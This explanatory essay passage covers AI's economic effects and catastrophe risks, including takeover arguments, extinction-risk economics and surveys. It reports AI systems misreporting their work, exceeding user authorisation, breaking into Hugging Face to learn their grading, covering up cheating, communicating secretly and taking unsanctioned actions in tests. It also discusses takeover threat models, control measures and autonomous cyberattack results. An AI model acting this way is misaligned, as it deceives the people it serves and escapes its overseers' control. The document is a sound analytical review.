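Even if a government could change the direction of AI, it might choose badly. In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, Gans objects that he still does not know what the term means after reading Acemoglu and colleagues' paper. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) argues that a technology's effects on jobs are unpredictable and depend on millions of business decisions that officials in Washington cannot plan.

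Supporters of steering disagree about some real cases. In 2021, Korinek and Stiglitz gave navigation systems as an example of technology that helps workers, because the systems let people who don't know a city work as drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues do not count ride-hailing as pro-worker, because it made taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets almost worthless. By their figures, the average earnings of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67% of the national average in 2000 to 55% in 2018. Both descriptions are accurate, but Korinek and Stiglitz emphasise the new drivers, while Acemoglu and colleagues emphasise those already in the job.

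The effect can also depend on how an employer uses a tool. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an assistant called Empowerment Companion, which gives cleaners instructions and checks their work, as potentially pro-worker. They reject that label for Amazon's Flex app, which assigns work to delivery drivers and monitors them. They suspect that the two are technically very similar and differ mainly in the employer's intention. A subsidy intended for tools like Empowerment Companion could therefore pay for tools like Flex.

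This criticism applies strongly to subsidies for particular products, but much less to equal taxes on labour and machinery, which would not require officials to judge any tool. Korinek and Stiglitz also suggest that governments could promise to reward or tax innovations once their effects were clear. Inventors, who often know more than officials about what a tool will do, would then have a reason to consider those effects in advance. This would work only if inventors believed the promise, which a later government might not keep.

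### The power companies already have

Critics of the AI industry object that talk about the future can hide who has power now. The AI Now Institute argues that promises of AGI give governments an excuse not to deal with AI's present effects, and the same objection applies to promises of better jobs. A company can say that its AI will eventually make workers more valuable while using today's AI to watch them more closely.

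Acemoglu and colleagues describe this happening at Teleperformance, a call-centre company. Cameras in employees' homes in Colombia fed an AI system that flagged people for eating at their desks or looking at a phone, and sent screenshots to managers. Such monitoring can reduce pay as well as privacy, because a manager who can enforce obedience has less need to reward good work.

Workers may also have to help build their own replacements. Firms increasingly train AI on recordings of how their best employees work, and Acemoglu and colleagues warn that those employees become expendable once the training is finished. If companies already own the recordings and control the models, a later government that wanted to steer AI towards helping workers would have less to bargain with. This is a reason to decide early who holds the rights to expertise and data, even for those who think nobody can predict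 which AI tools will help.

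## How transformation could lead to catastrophe, and the replies

Taxes, subsidies and data rights can steer AI only while people are still in charge of it. People who fear a catastrophe usually fear one of three outcomes. Somebody could misuse obedient AI to kill on a huge scale. Misaligned AI, which pursues aims its makers did not intend, could take control by deception or force. Or people could hand over so much work and so many decisions to AI that they lose their influence without any conflict. These dangers depend on very different amounts of economic change, so a forecast of slow growth is reassuring about some and almost irrelevant to others.

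### How much transformation each route requires

| Route | What AI must be able to do | Who must use it | What slow economic growth would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | One dangerous thing, at expert level | A few attackers | Almost nothing |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | Outwit the people trying to stop it | A few institutions that trust it with important access | Less danger if AI is weak, but not if businesses are just slow to adopt it |
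| Gradual loss of influence | Most of the work and decisions that now depend on people | Most of the economy and government | Less danger for now |

As Jones pointed out when discussing weak links, an ability that adds little to economic output can still be very dangerous. Suppose 1,000 people would release a deadly virus if they could, but only one of them has the skill. If an AI tutor trained another 49, there would be fifty times as many capable attackers, with no noticeable change in GDP.

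A takeover would require AI much more capable than today's, with access to something important, such as an AI company's computers or an army's weapons. But the AI would not have to spread through the economy first, so it matters why growth is slow. If AI adds little to output because it can't do difficult work, it probably can't seize power either. But a model inside a laboratory could still be extremely dangerous if growth is slow because hospitals and law firms take decades to reorganise.

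### The argument for extinction

The starkest case for a takeover comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth. The argument has roughly five steps:

1. Companies grow AI instead of designing it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can read the model's aims from those numbers.
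2. Training a system to behave well does not reliably give it the aims its makers wanted. Evolution favoured people who ate energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with no energy in them.
3. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. A superintelligence would therefore have reason to take resources and resist control.
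4. People would lose the conflict, because a superintelligence would find methods they had never thought of.
5. People would get only one try. They can practise on weaker systems, but their methods would have to work the first time on a system able to kill them all.

In this argument, people die because the AI takes things they need and uses them for something else, not because it hates them. The argument depends on superintelligence but not on economic growth. Self-improvement is the usual reason to expect superintelligence soon, but the five steps don't depend on how quickly it arrives.

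Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, shares many of these worries but doesn't think every superintelligence would be fatal. In 2025 he and his colleagues traced the danger to agents, which are systems that act in the world to achieve goals, and proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without acting. That could remove much of the danger if companies settled for it. But customers want agents that complete tasks, so a company that sold only explanations and predictions would give up a large part of the market.

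The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more cautious case for the risk of an AI takeover in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). His argument relies less than some others on rapid self-improvement or on one actor dominating the world, so doubting both is not enough to dismiss it. He estimated the probability of six claims about the years up to 2070, assuming for each that the preceding ones were true.

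| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms people at powerful tasks, makes plans and understands its own position in the world | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
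| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. The numbers are personal judgments, but they make it easier to see where people disagree. Someone who thinks companies are now certain to build such systems would get about 10% from the other four figures. Someone who thinks people could nearly always contain a misbehaving AI might put the chance of a permanent loss of power at 4% instead of 40%, which would reduce Carlsmith's original 5% to 0.5%.

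### Whether capable AI would seek power

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith says an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its users nor its designers intended, for instance by manipulating them. Power is useful for so many goals that many kinds of advanced agents might have a reason to do this.

But an agent with a reason to want some power may have no reason to overthrow humanity. An agent that books hotels needs a budget but would gain almost nothing from owning a bank, and trying to steal one would put the booking at risk. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* also argues that machines can be more or less single-minded. A perfect maximiser would judge everything in the world by how well it served one goal, but no physical machine could do the necessary calculations. Real machines lie on a spectrum from a thermostat to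 a system that would build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees.

This is a strong objection to the claim that almost any aim leads to conflict, but it leaves open how far along the spectrum companies will go. Companies want agents that keep working when they meet obstacles, and an agent trained to do this may treat a user's limits as obstacles too.

OpenAI seems to have run into this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026 but decided in September not to release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it had also become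 better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles.

On the normal-technology view, this looks like ordinary product testing, in which a company found a fault and held the product back. People who fear a takeover can answer that the more capable model was also less obedient, and that tests miss any faults a model manages to hide. The case is good evidence that capability can improve while alignment gets worse, but much weaker evidence that AI will seek power for its own purposes, because the model overstepped its limits to finish work that people had given it.

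An essay in Persuasion, replying to a call for a treaty banning superintelligence, denies that AI will "grow its own goals". It adds that AI is more likely to save humanity than destroy it, since the same systems that could design a virus could also design a vaccine. That is a good reason to value AI, but the vaccine could still arrive too late for many people.

### Whether people can keep power from capable AI

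In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that capability automatically brings power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. In their view, people could lose control of a capable AI only after it had acquired a great deal of power. They argue that people who expect superintelligence have largely given up on preventing AI from acquiring that power, so they try to make sure that an arbitrarily powerful AI would act in human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI from becoming that powerful.

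The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the same distinction in *the mistake of conflating intelligence*. He argues that brilliance at science and skill at gaining power are different things, so an AI could have one without the other. Physicists do not run the world, he points out, and anyone who defines intelligence as power has to call Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel still thinks AI could seek power.

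The distinction between capability and power is sound, but it gives less protection than it seems to, partly because people voluntarily hand power to useful systems. An agent that waits for approval at every step is slower than a rival's agent that doesn't, so a company under competitive pressure has a reason to remove the checks. A capable system can also use hacking to gain power that nobody agreed to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people working with AI can match AI working alone, but this helps only if the AI they work with is trustworthy. If all the best models came from similar training and shared the same fault, people could be relying on one misaligned system to guard against another.

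How well ordinary safeguards work became a practical question in the summer of 2026. Hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a test gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* adds that the agents secretly used message boards to communicate and covered up their cheating. The essay, whose two writers have long been sceptical of predictions of technological doom, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but points out that software can do terrible damage without a will of its own.

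Many security practitioners blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions, while many AI safety researchers saw a failure of alignment that would get worse as agents learned to reason covertly. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) try to combine the two accounts in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They agree with the security practitioners that known methods of control, which limit what an AI can do whatever its aims are, would have prevented the break-in. They expect extra spending on control to achieve more than extra spending on alignment, which means trying to give an AI the right aims.

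Their claim has become more conditional, though. In 2025 they argued that people could stay in control of AI without technical breakthroughs or drastic policies. They now say control is not a solved problem and will keep pace with better agents only if companies and governments invest enough in it. They also admit that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing.

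This has also happened outside the companies racing to release products. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which exists largely to test dangerous models, disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In September it reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra tried to tamper with other people's software without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. If specialists can lose track of agents during a routine test, controlling them is harder than "basic precautions" suggests.

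The incidents are also evidence about whether people would get only one try. Kapoor and Narayanan think they support the idea of continuity, because agents misbehaved in public while still far from capable of serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. In *'Warning shots' for AI*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours treats the same events as a sign of what more capable systems might do, and thinks a loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years.

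These readings are compatible. Early failures give people a chance to learn, as Kapoor and Narayanan hope, which weakens the claim that everything depends on one try. But people know only about the failures of agents they caught. If later agents got better at hiding, known incidents could become rarer even as the danger grew.

### The exchange of May 2026

Derek Thompson, a journalist, wrote in May 2026 that AI's effects on the economy had so far been those of a normal technology, with average growth and American unemployment below 5%. But he did not draw the same conclusion about its dangers. He argued that AI models develop new abilities that their makers didn't plan and may not even know about, so past technologies are a poor guide to what AI might suddenly be able to do. He added that AI, unlike cars, might be able to improve itself.

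Kapoor and Narayanan replied in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that they had always made two separate arguments. They base their forecast about jobs on slow diffusion, and their view of misuse on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more and how well society prepares. They conceded that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

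This concession matters because many readers had taken slow diffusion as a reason to worry less about all of AI's risks. A LessWrong critique, *ai is not normal technology*, had accused Narayanan and Kapoor of making the same leap by inferring from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with earlier technologies. After the reply to Thompson, that accusation no longer fits what they say about misuse.

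Kapoor and Narayanan support their optimism about defence with the history of computer security. In the early years of the internet, worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping websites. Companies responded with better browsers and operating systems, faster repairs, and rewards for people who reported flaws. For years, automated tools have also been far better than people at finding certain flaws. Anyone could download these tools, but they came to be used mainly for defence, partly because defenders can inspect their own systems more deeply than outsiders can.

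The precedent is encouraging but covers only part of what AI can now do. The older tools found flaws, but attackers still needed the skill to turn a flaw into a working attack and carry it through a network, and AI agents can do those steps too. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect a rough transition, with schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk.

Their account of diffusion makes this problem worse. Attackers can use a new model on the day they get it, while defenders are often the same institutions that take years to adopt new technology. A hospital that needs ten years to reorganise around AI may keep its staff employed for those ten years, but it may also leave its computers exposed to attack.

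### Attack and defence after the December test

Researchers cannot settle from theory alone whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) listed nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. It predicted that cyber would be among the first fields AI changes, because everything in it is already digital.

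The strongest recent evidence came on 1 December 2026, when AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The models received a single goal, to gain administrative control of the research department's systems, and had to work out how to achieve it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate under these conditions is probably higher.

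Progress had been fast. In the spring, AISI had found that the best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, finished an earlier and weaker 32-step network in 3 of 10 attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Thompson's point about unexpected abilities looks stronger because even the specialists who built the test were surprised.

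The conditions still differed from a real attack in important ways, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) explains:

- The models ran without their usual safeguards.
- Automated security software was running, but no person or AI was watching for an intruder and responding.
- A setup error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to put beyond their reach, although they had no login details.
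- One standard Windows protection was off, and the systems lacked the latest security updates.
- The network was small and had no real users or cloud services.

Most of these conditions made the test easier than breaking into a well-run company would be. But the model might have done better with a larger budget or a human expert guiding it, and many real organisations have weaker defences than Zero Energy did.

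The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. If an attempt on a real network cost the same and only 1% of attempts worked, an attacker would pay about $17,000 for each success. Criminals could easily afford that and could run many attempts at once. The missing security team matters because a good team that noticed the intruder within an hour or two would have time to shut it out, but small organisations rarely have anyone watching at night.

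A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber ability by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had already said during Astra's development that it could not rule this out. Peter Haigh, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the December result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

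Safeguards on public models give defenders some time until similar abilities reach open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. In 2026 AISI measured this delay for cyber abilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It cautioned that open models might not reproduce the latest jumps on the same schedule. Haigh expects open models to match Astra during 2027.

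Defenders will have access to the same models, and the largest companies will probably use them well. Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, doubts that everyone else will be protected too, and expects weaker organisations to go years without repairs. He thinks attackers have the advantage for now, though better defensive AI may eventually restore a balance. Kapoor and Narayanan came close to this view in their September essay, written before the Zero Energy result. They thought it plausible that AI agents would upset the balance, and considered the evidence strong enough for urgent action.

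Cyberattacks could cause a catastrophe if they disabled power or water for weeks or helped someone obtain a dangerous pathogen, though a break-in at a company usually does far less harm. Hacking could also help an AI take over, because an AI that can break into computers can get money, information and places to run copies of itself without anyone's permission.

Biological attacks are harder to automate fully. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skills, each of which gives defenders a chance to intervene. In the earlier example, suppose AI gave 50 would-be attackers the knowledge to make a virus. If each of these three requirements stopped half of the remaining attackers, about six would succeed. If each stopped 90%, the expected number would be 0.05. Ordinary barriers can therefore greatly reduce the danger if they are strong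 and AI doesn't also help attackers get past them. But a single success could kill millions, so defenders would need a far better record than is normal in computer security, where companies expect some attacks to get through.

### Losing influence without a fight

People could also lose control even if every AI did what its owner wanted. Jan Kulveit and co-authors made the best-known version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Like Keller, they worry that governments would have less reason to listen to citizens whose work they no longer needed. Companies could stop needing people as staff and customers, and institutions could keep functioning while ignoring most people. This could happen without any single decision looking like a mistake, since each company that replaced a manager with AI might only be keeping up with its competitors.

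Narayanan and Kapoor expect almost the opposite. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they predict that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI, so people would give up routine tasks but still make the decisions. But a manager who approves a thousand AI decisions a day and understands ten of them has mostly nominal control, so this arrangement will last only if human supervision stays meaningful.

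Doubts about fast growth are more relevant to this route than to any other. If AI takes decades to spread, voters and legislators have decades to notice what is happening and object. Bottlenecks would also give workers leverage. In the ten-task economy described earlier, output falls to nothing if a single task goes undone, so workers who still did even one of the tasks could halt the economy by striking.

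But people could lose influence in the institutions that matter most without average growth showing it. If an army let AI choose its targets, or a government let AI decide whom to investigate, ordinary people would lose a great deal of protection even though GDP would hardly change. Soldiers and officials can refuse an order they think is wrong, and rulers have often depended on their cooperation. An obedient AI would remove that check without going rogue. Armies and ministries usually adopt technology slowly, though a war could make them hurry.

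## Weighing large benefits against a chance of extinction

Two people could agree that advanced AI would probably make everyone ten times richer, and that it has a 10% chance of killing everyone, yet disagree about whether to build it. They might disagree about how much good extra wealth does, whether people not yet born count, or who may take such a risk on everyone's behalf. Economists and philosophers have worked out how much risk would be acceptable under different answers to these questions.

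### A gamble on being ten times richer

Suppose we had a single choice to accept or reject a new AI system that would permanently raise everyone's consumption tenfold with probability 1 − p and kill everyone with probability p. This is an illustration, not a calibrated model. Its value of life comes from *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), in which the Stanford economist Charles Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, about six times the average American's annual consumption of about $40,000.

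Set present consumption, c, at 1 and the value of being dead at 0. The answer then depends on how quickly extra consumption stops making life better. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being:

value of a year = 6 + ln(c)

A year is worth 6 today and 6 + ln(10), or about 8.3, after a tenfold rise. If p is the chance of extinction, the gamble is worth taking when (1 − p) × 8.3 is more than 6, so p has to be below 1 − 6/8.3, or about 28%.

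Economists call the speed at which utility flattens its curvature, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. With a curvature of 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before:

value of a year = 7 − 1/c

A year today is still worth 6, but a year with ten times the consumption is worth only 6.9, so the limit on p falls to 1 − 6/6.9, or about 13%. Unlimited wealth would raise the value of a year only to 7, and the limit to 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. With logarithmic utility, unlimited wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

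Jones points out that poorer people have more reason to accept a risk of extinction in exchange for economic gains. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the average would accept a risk of about 26% for a tenfold rise in consumption, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept only about 6%. The distribution of the gains matters too, because anyone whose income stayed the same would have no economic reason to accept any risk.

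### How much risk growth could justify

In the first of Jones's two models, people decide how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending humanity each year. At today's incomes, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, so a 1% chance of extinction is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. The 10% gain is larger, so people should start running the AI. As they grow richer, their lives become more valuable relative to their consumption, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

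With logarithmic utility, they should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction would be about one in three. With a curvature of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. But a yearly risk of 2% would be as bad as losing 12% of consumption, so they should never start, even with logarithmic utility. Jones made up both yearly risk figures to show how much the answer depends on them.

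The second model is closer to the one-off gamble. Society takes a single immediate risk, after which consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%, or immediately becomes infinite. In some versions, AI also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the largest acceptable risk of extinction.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
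|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a curvature of 2, infinite consumption justifies a 7% risk of extinction in Jones's model, compared with 14% in the one-off gamble, because people in the model would also grow richer without AI.

Jones considers curvatures above 1 more realistic, in line with much of the economic literature. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) likewise finds that with curvature above 1, society should tolerate very little extinction risk, however much AI accelerates growth. If so, the dispute over whether AI will bring ordinary or explosive growth has little bearing on how much extinction risk to accept.

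### Why longer lives change the answer

Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk far more than infinite consumption does, unless utility is close to logarithmic. In the one-off gamble, when utility has a curvature of 2, infinite consumption adds at most 1 to the value of a year that is already worth 6, while an extra year of life adds 6. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years and left consumption unchanged, the gamble would be worth taking up to an extinction risk of 50%, whatever the curvature. Jones's limits are lower mainly because his model gives less weight to later years.

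The strongest reason to accept a substantial risk is therefore medical. Amodei's prediction that lifespans could double to 150 matters more here than any forecast of GDP. A smaller medical gain would justify much less risk. If AI extended the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 44, the highest acceptable chance of extinction would be about 9%. Medical benefits also count in favour of a dangerous system only if people couldn't get them from a safer one. If specialised models could design the same drugs, the extra years would be no reason to build a superintelligence.

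### People alive today and people not yet born

In Jones's models, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person faces the same risk either way. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse. Extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) gave future generations full weight. He estimated that humanity loses the chance of more than ten trillion human lives for every second it delays settling the surrounding galaxies. But galaxies last for billions of years, and one percent of a billion years is ten million years, so he concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who cares only about existing people would have to balance safety against speed, because those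 people could die of old age during the delay.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works through this second view. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease rather than to Russian roulette, the more common comparison, because about 170,000 people already die every day. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. Under these assumptions, launching it would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction was below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the chance would have to be below 33%.

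The two views can lead to opposite decisions even when the facts are the same. Suppose the risk is 10% now and would be 5% after twenty years of safety research. On Bostrom's 2026 assumptions, launching now gives existing people an average of 1,260 more years. Waiting gives them about 820, because nearly 40% would die during the wait. But for someone who counts all future people equally, cutting the risk by five percentage points would justify waiting more than 50 million years.

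Jones found an exception to the rule that caring about the future means accepting less risk. If AI halves the death rate and people barely discount the future, an extinction risk of up to about 90% is acceptable, because every later generation would also live longer. However, this calculation compares using AI now with never using it. If people could build a safer system a century later, most of those generations would live longer anyway.

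In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that choosing the best date would also require considering important factors beyond the interests of existing people. In the discussion of the paper, one commenter defends considering only existing people by pointing out that governments usually consider even fewer, since they care relatively little about foreigners.

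### When waiting is better

Even when a gamble is worth taking, it can be better to wait. Suppose that in the tenfold gamble p is 10% today, but five years of research would reduce it to 5%. Over the next 40 years, with logarithmic utility, gambling now has an expected value of about 299 (40 × 0.9 × 8.3). Waiting gives five years worth 6 each, then 35 years under the safer gamble, for about 306 (5 × 6 + 35 × 0.95 × 8.3). Waiting is also better with a curvature of 2. Jones says it may be best to delay until nobody can reduce the risk further, and only then apply limits like those in the table.

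Bostrom calculates how long existing people should wait if safety research cuts the risk by a fixed proportion each year. These results treat all years of life as equally valuable:

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
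| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

For example, if the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year raises the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 82%. This relative improvement of 2.5% is about the same as the average person's chance of dying during the year, so waiting much longer is not worthwhile.

These answers depend on how much people value the distant future. If they discount later years of life by 3% a year, and safety research achieves nothing, the advice at a 50% risk of extinction changes from launching immediately to never launching. Much of the case for launching quickly comes from centuries of extra life that many people would give little weight.

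Bostrom also suggests moving quickly until the AI system exists and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely, because researchers may learn fastest once they can test the actual system. But a pause could drive development into less careful countries, or become permanent. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

The suggestion also requires developers to stop at the most valuable moment. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones described the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company reasons that the others will continue even if it stops, and that it might be safer than they are. If one company could halve its own risk by waiting a year, but its rival launched immediately, the delay would protect nobody.

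### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes AI development will go ahead and asks how much reducing the risk is worth. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States lost about 4% of GDP by reducing activity in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person.

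How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. In his central case, Jones assumes that the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He concludes that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. Across ten million simulations with other assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, though it was zero in a third of them.

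These percentages appear too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person, while lowering the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The March 2025 version of the model seems to measure the value of life in years of consumption but count ten years of spending as if it were one year's.

A simpler calculation avoids the problem. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost about $8,500 a person, which is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points. On Jones's central assumptions, it would cut the risk by only about 0.03 points. If the initial risk were 5% instead of 1%, the spending would cut it by about 0.17 points, which is worth twice the cost. Heavy spending is therefore easy to justify if the risk is several percent or researchers know how to reduce it, and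 much harder to justify otherwise.

This calculation gives no weight to future generations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments should prefer this kind of ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because giving full weight to everyone who might ever live would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They think this method already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do.

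### Risk without consent

Nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that might kill everyone, the way a patient can refuse surgery. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that in late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. The statement would require public buy-in even if an economist showed that taking the risk was good for the average person.

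Bostrom's comparison suggests the reply that people with fatal diseases have not consented to a delay either. He argues that people who are old, ill or poor generally have the most to gain from speed. This is a good reason to give them a say, but it doesn't justify letting a company decide for them. Governments impose small risks without asking each person, for example when they license power stations, but they answer to voters and can set limits.

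The people deciding when to launch AI may also want to take more risk than everyone else. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk than would be good for humanity. An executive who expects to die within thirty years could gain centuries of life from an early launch, and a fortune that most people would not share.

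### Whether anyone knows the probability

All these calculations need a value for p. In July 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a sound way to estimate it. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids using physics and thousands of observations of smaller impacts, but AI researchers have no comparable theory. That leaves personal judgment, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

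A forecaster's good record on other questions is weak evidence that their estimate of extinction risk is accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably which of them was better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers throughout a career without anyone being able to tell from their scores.

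Narayanan and Kapoor also object on democratic grounds. They think governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is. The comparison is a strong objection to multiplying a tiny probability by trillions of future lives. It is weaker against calculations that count only people alive today and assume a risk of several percent, though those still depend on an uncertain estimate of the risk.

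One reader replied that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor said that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but that claim is also hard to test. They want policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies should also work if the risk were high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, because restrictions limit freedom.

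That is a reasonable rule for a court or a legislature, but going ahead also relies on a judgment about p. In Jones's model with a curvature of 2, faster growth alone is worth the danger only if the chance of extinction is below 4.9%. People who favour going ahead for the sake of faster growth are assuming that the risk is lower, even if they refuse to put a number on it.

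## What surveys show about who disagrees and why

Researchers have asked thousands of people to estimate the risk of extinction from AI, though nobody can check these estimates. They have also asked economists, AI specialists and successful forecasters how much AI will change the economy. The answers give some evidence about what people disagree on, and weaker evidence about why.

### Whether economists disagree about AI or about its effects

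From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger and colleagues ran the most detailed survey of economic expectations. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. About half of the AI experts worked for AI companies and the rest for think tanks and research institutions. The questions took eight hours to answer on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

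Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people:

- Slow progress: AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- Moderate progress: AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
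- Rapid progress: AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how many people use it. On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual growth in the United States.

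| Group | 2045–49, all things considered | 2025–29, if progress is rapid | 2045–49, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

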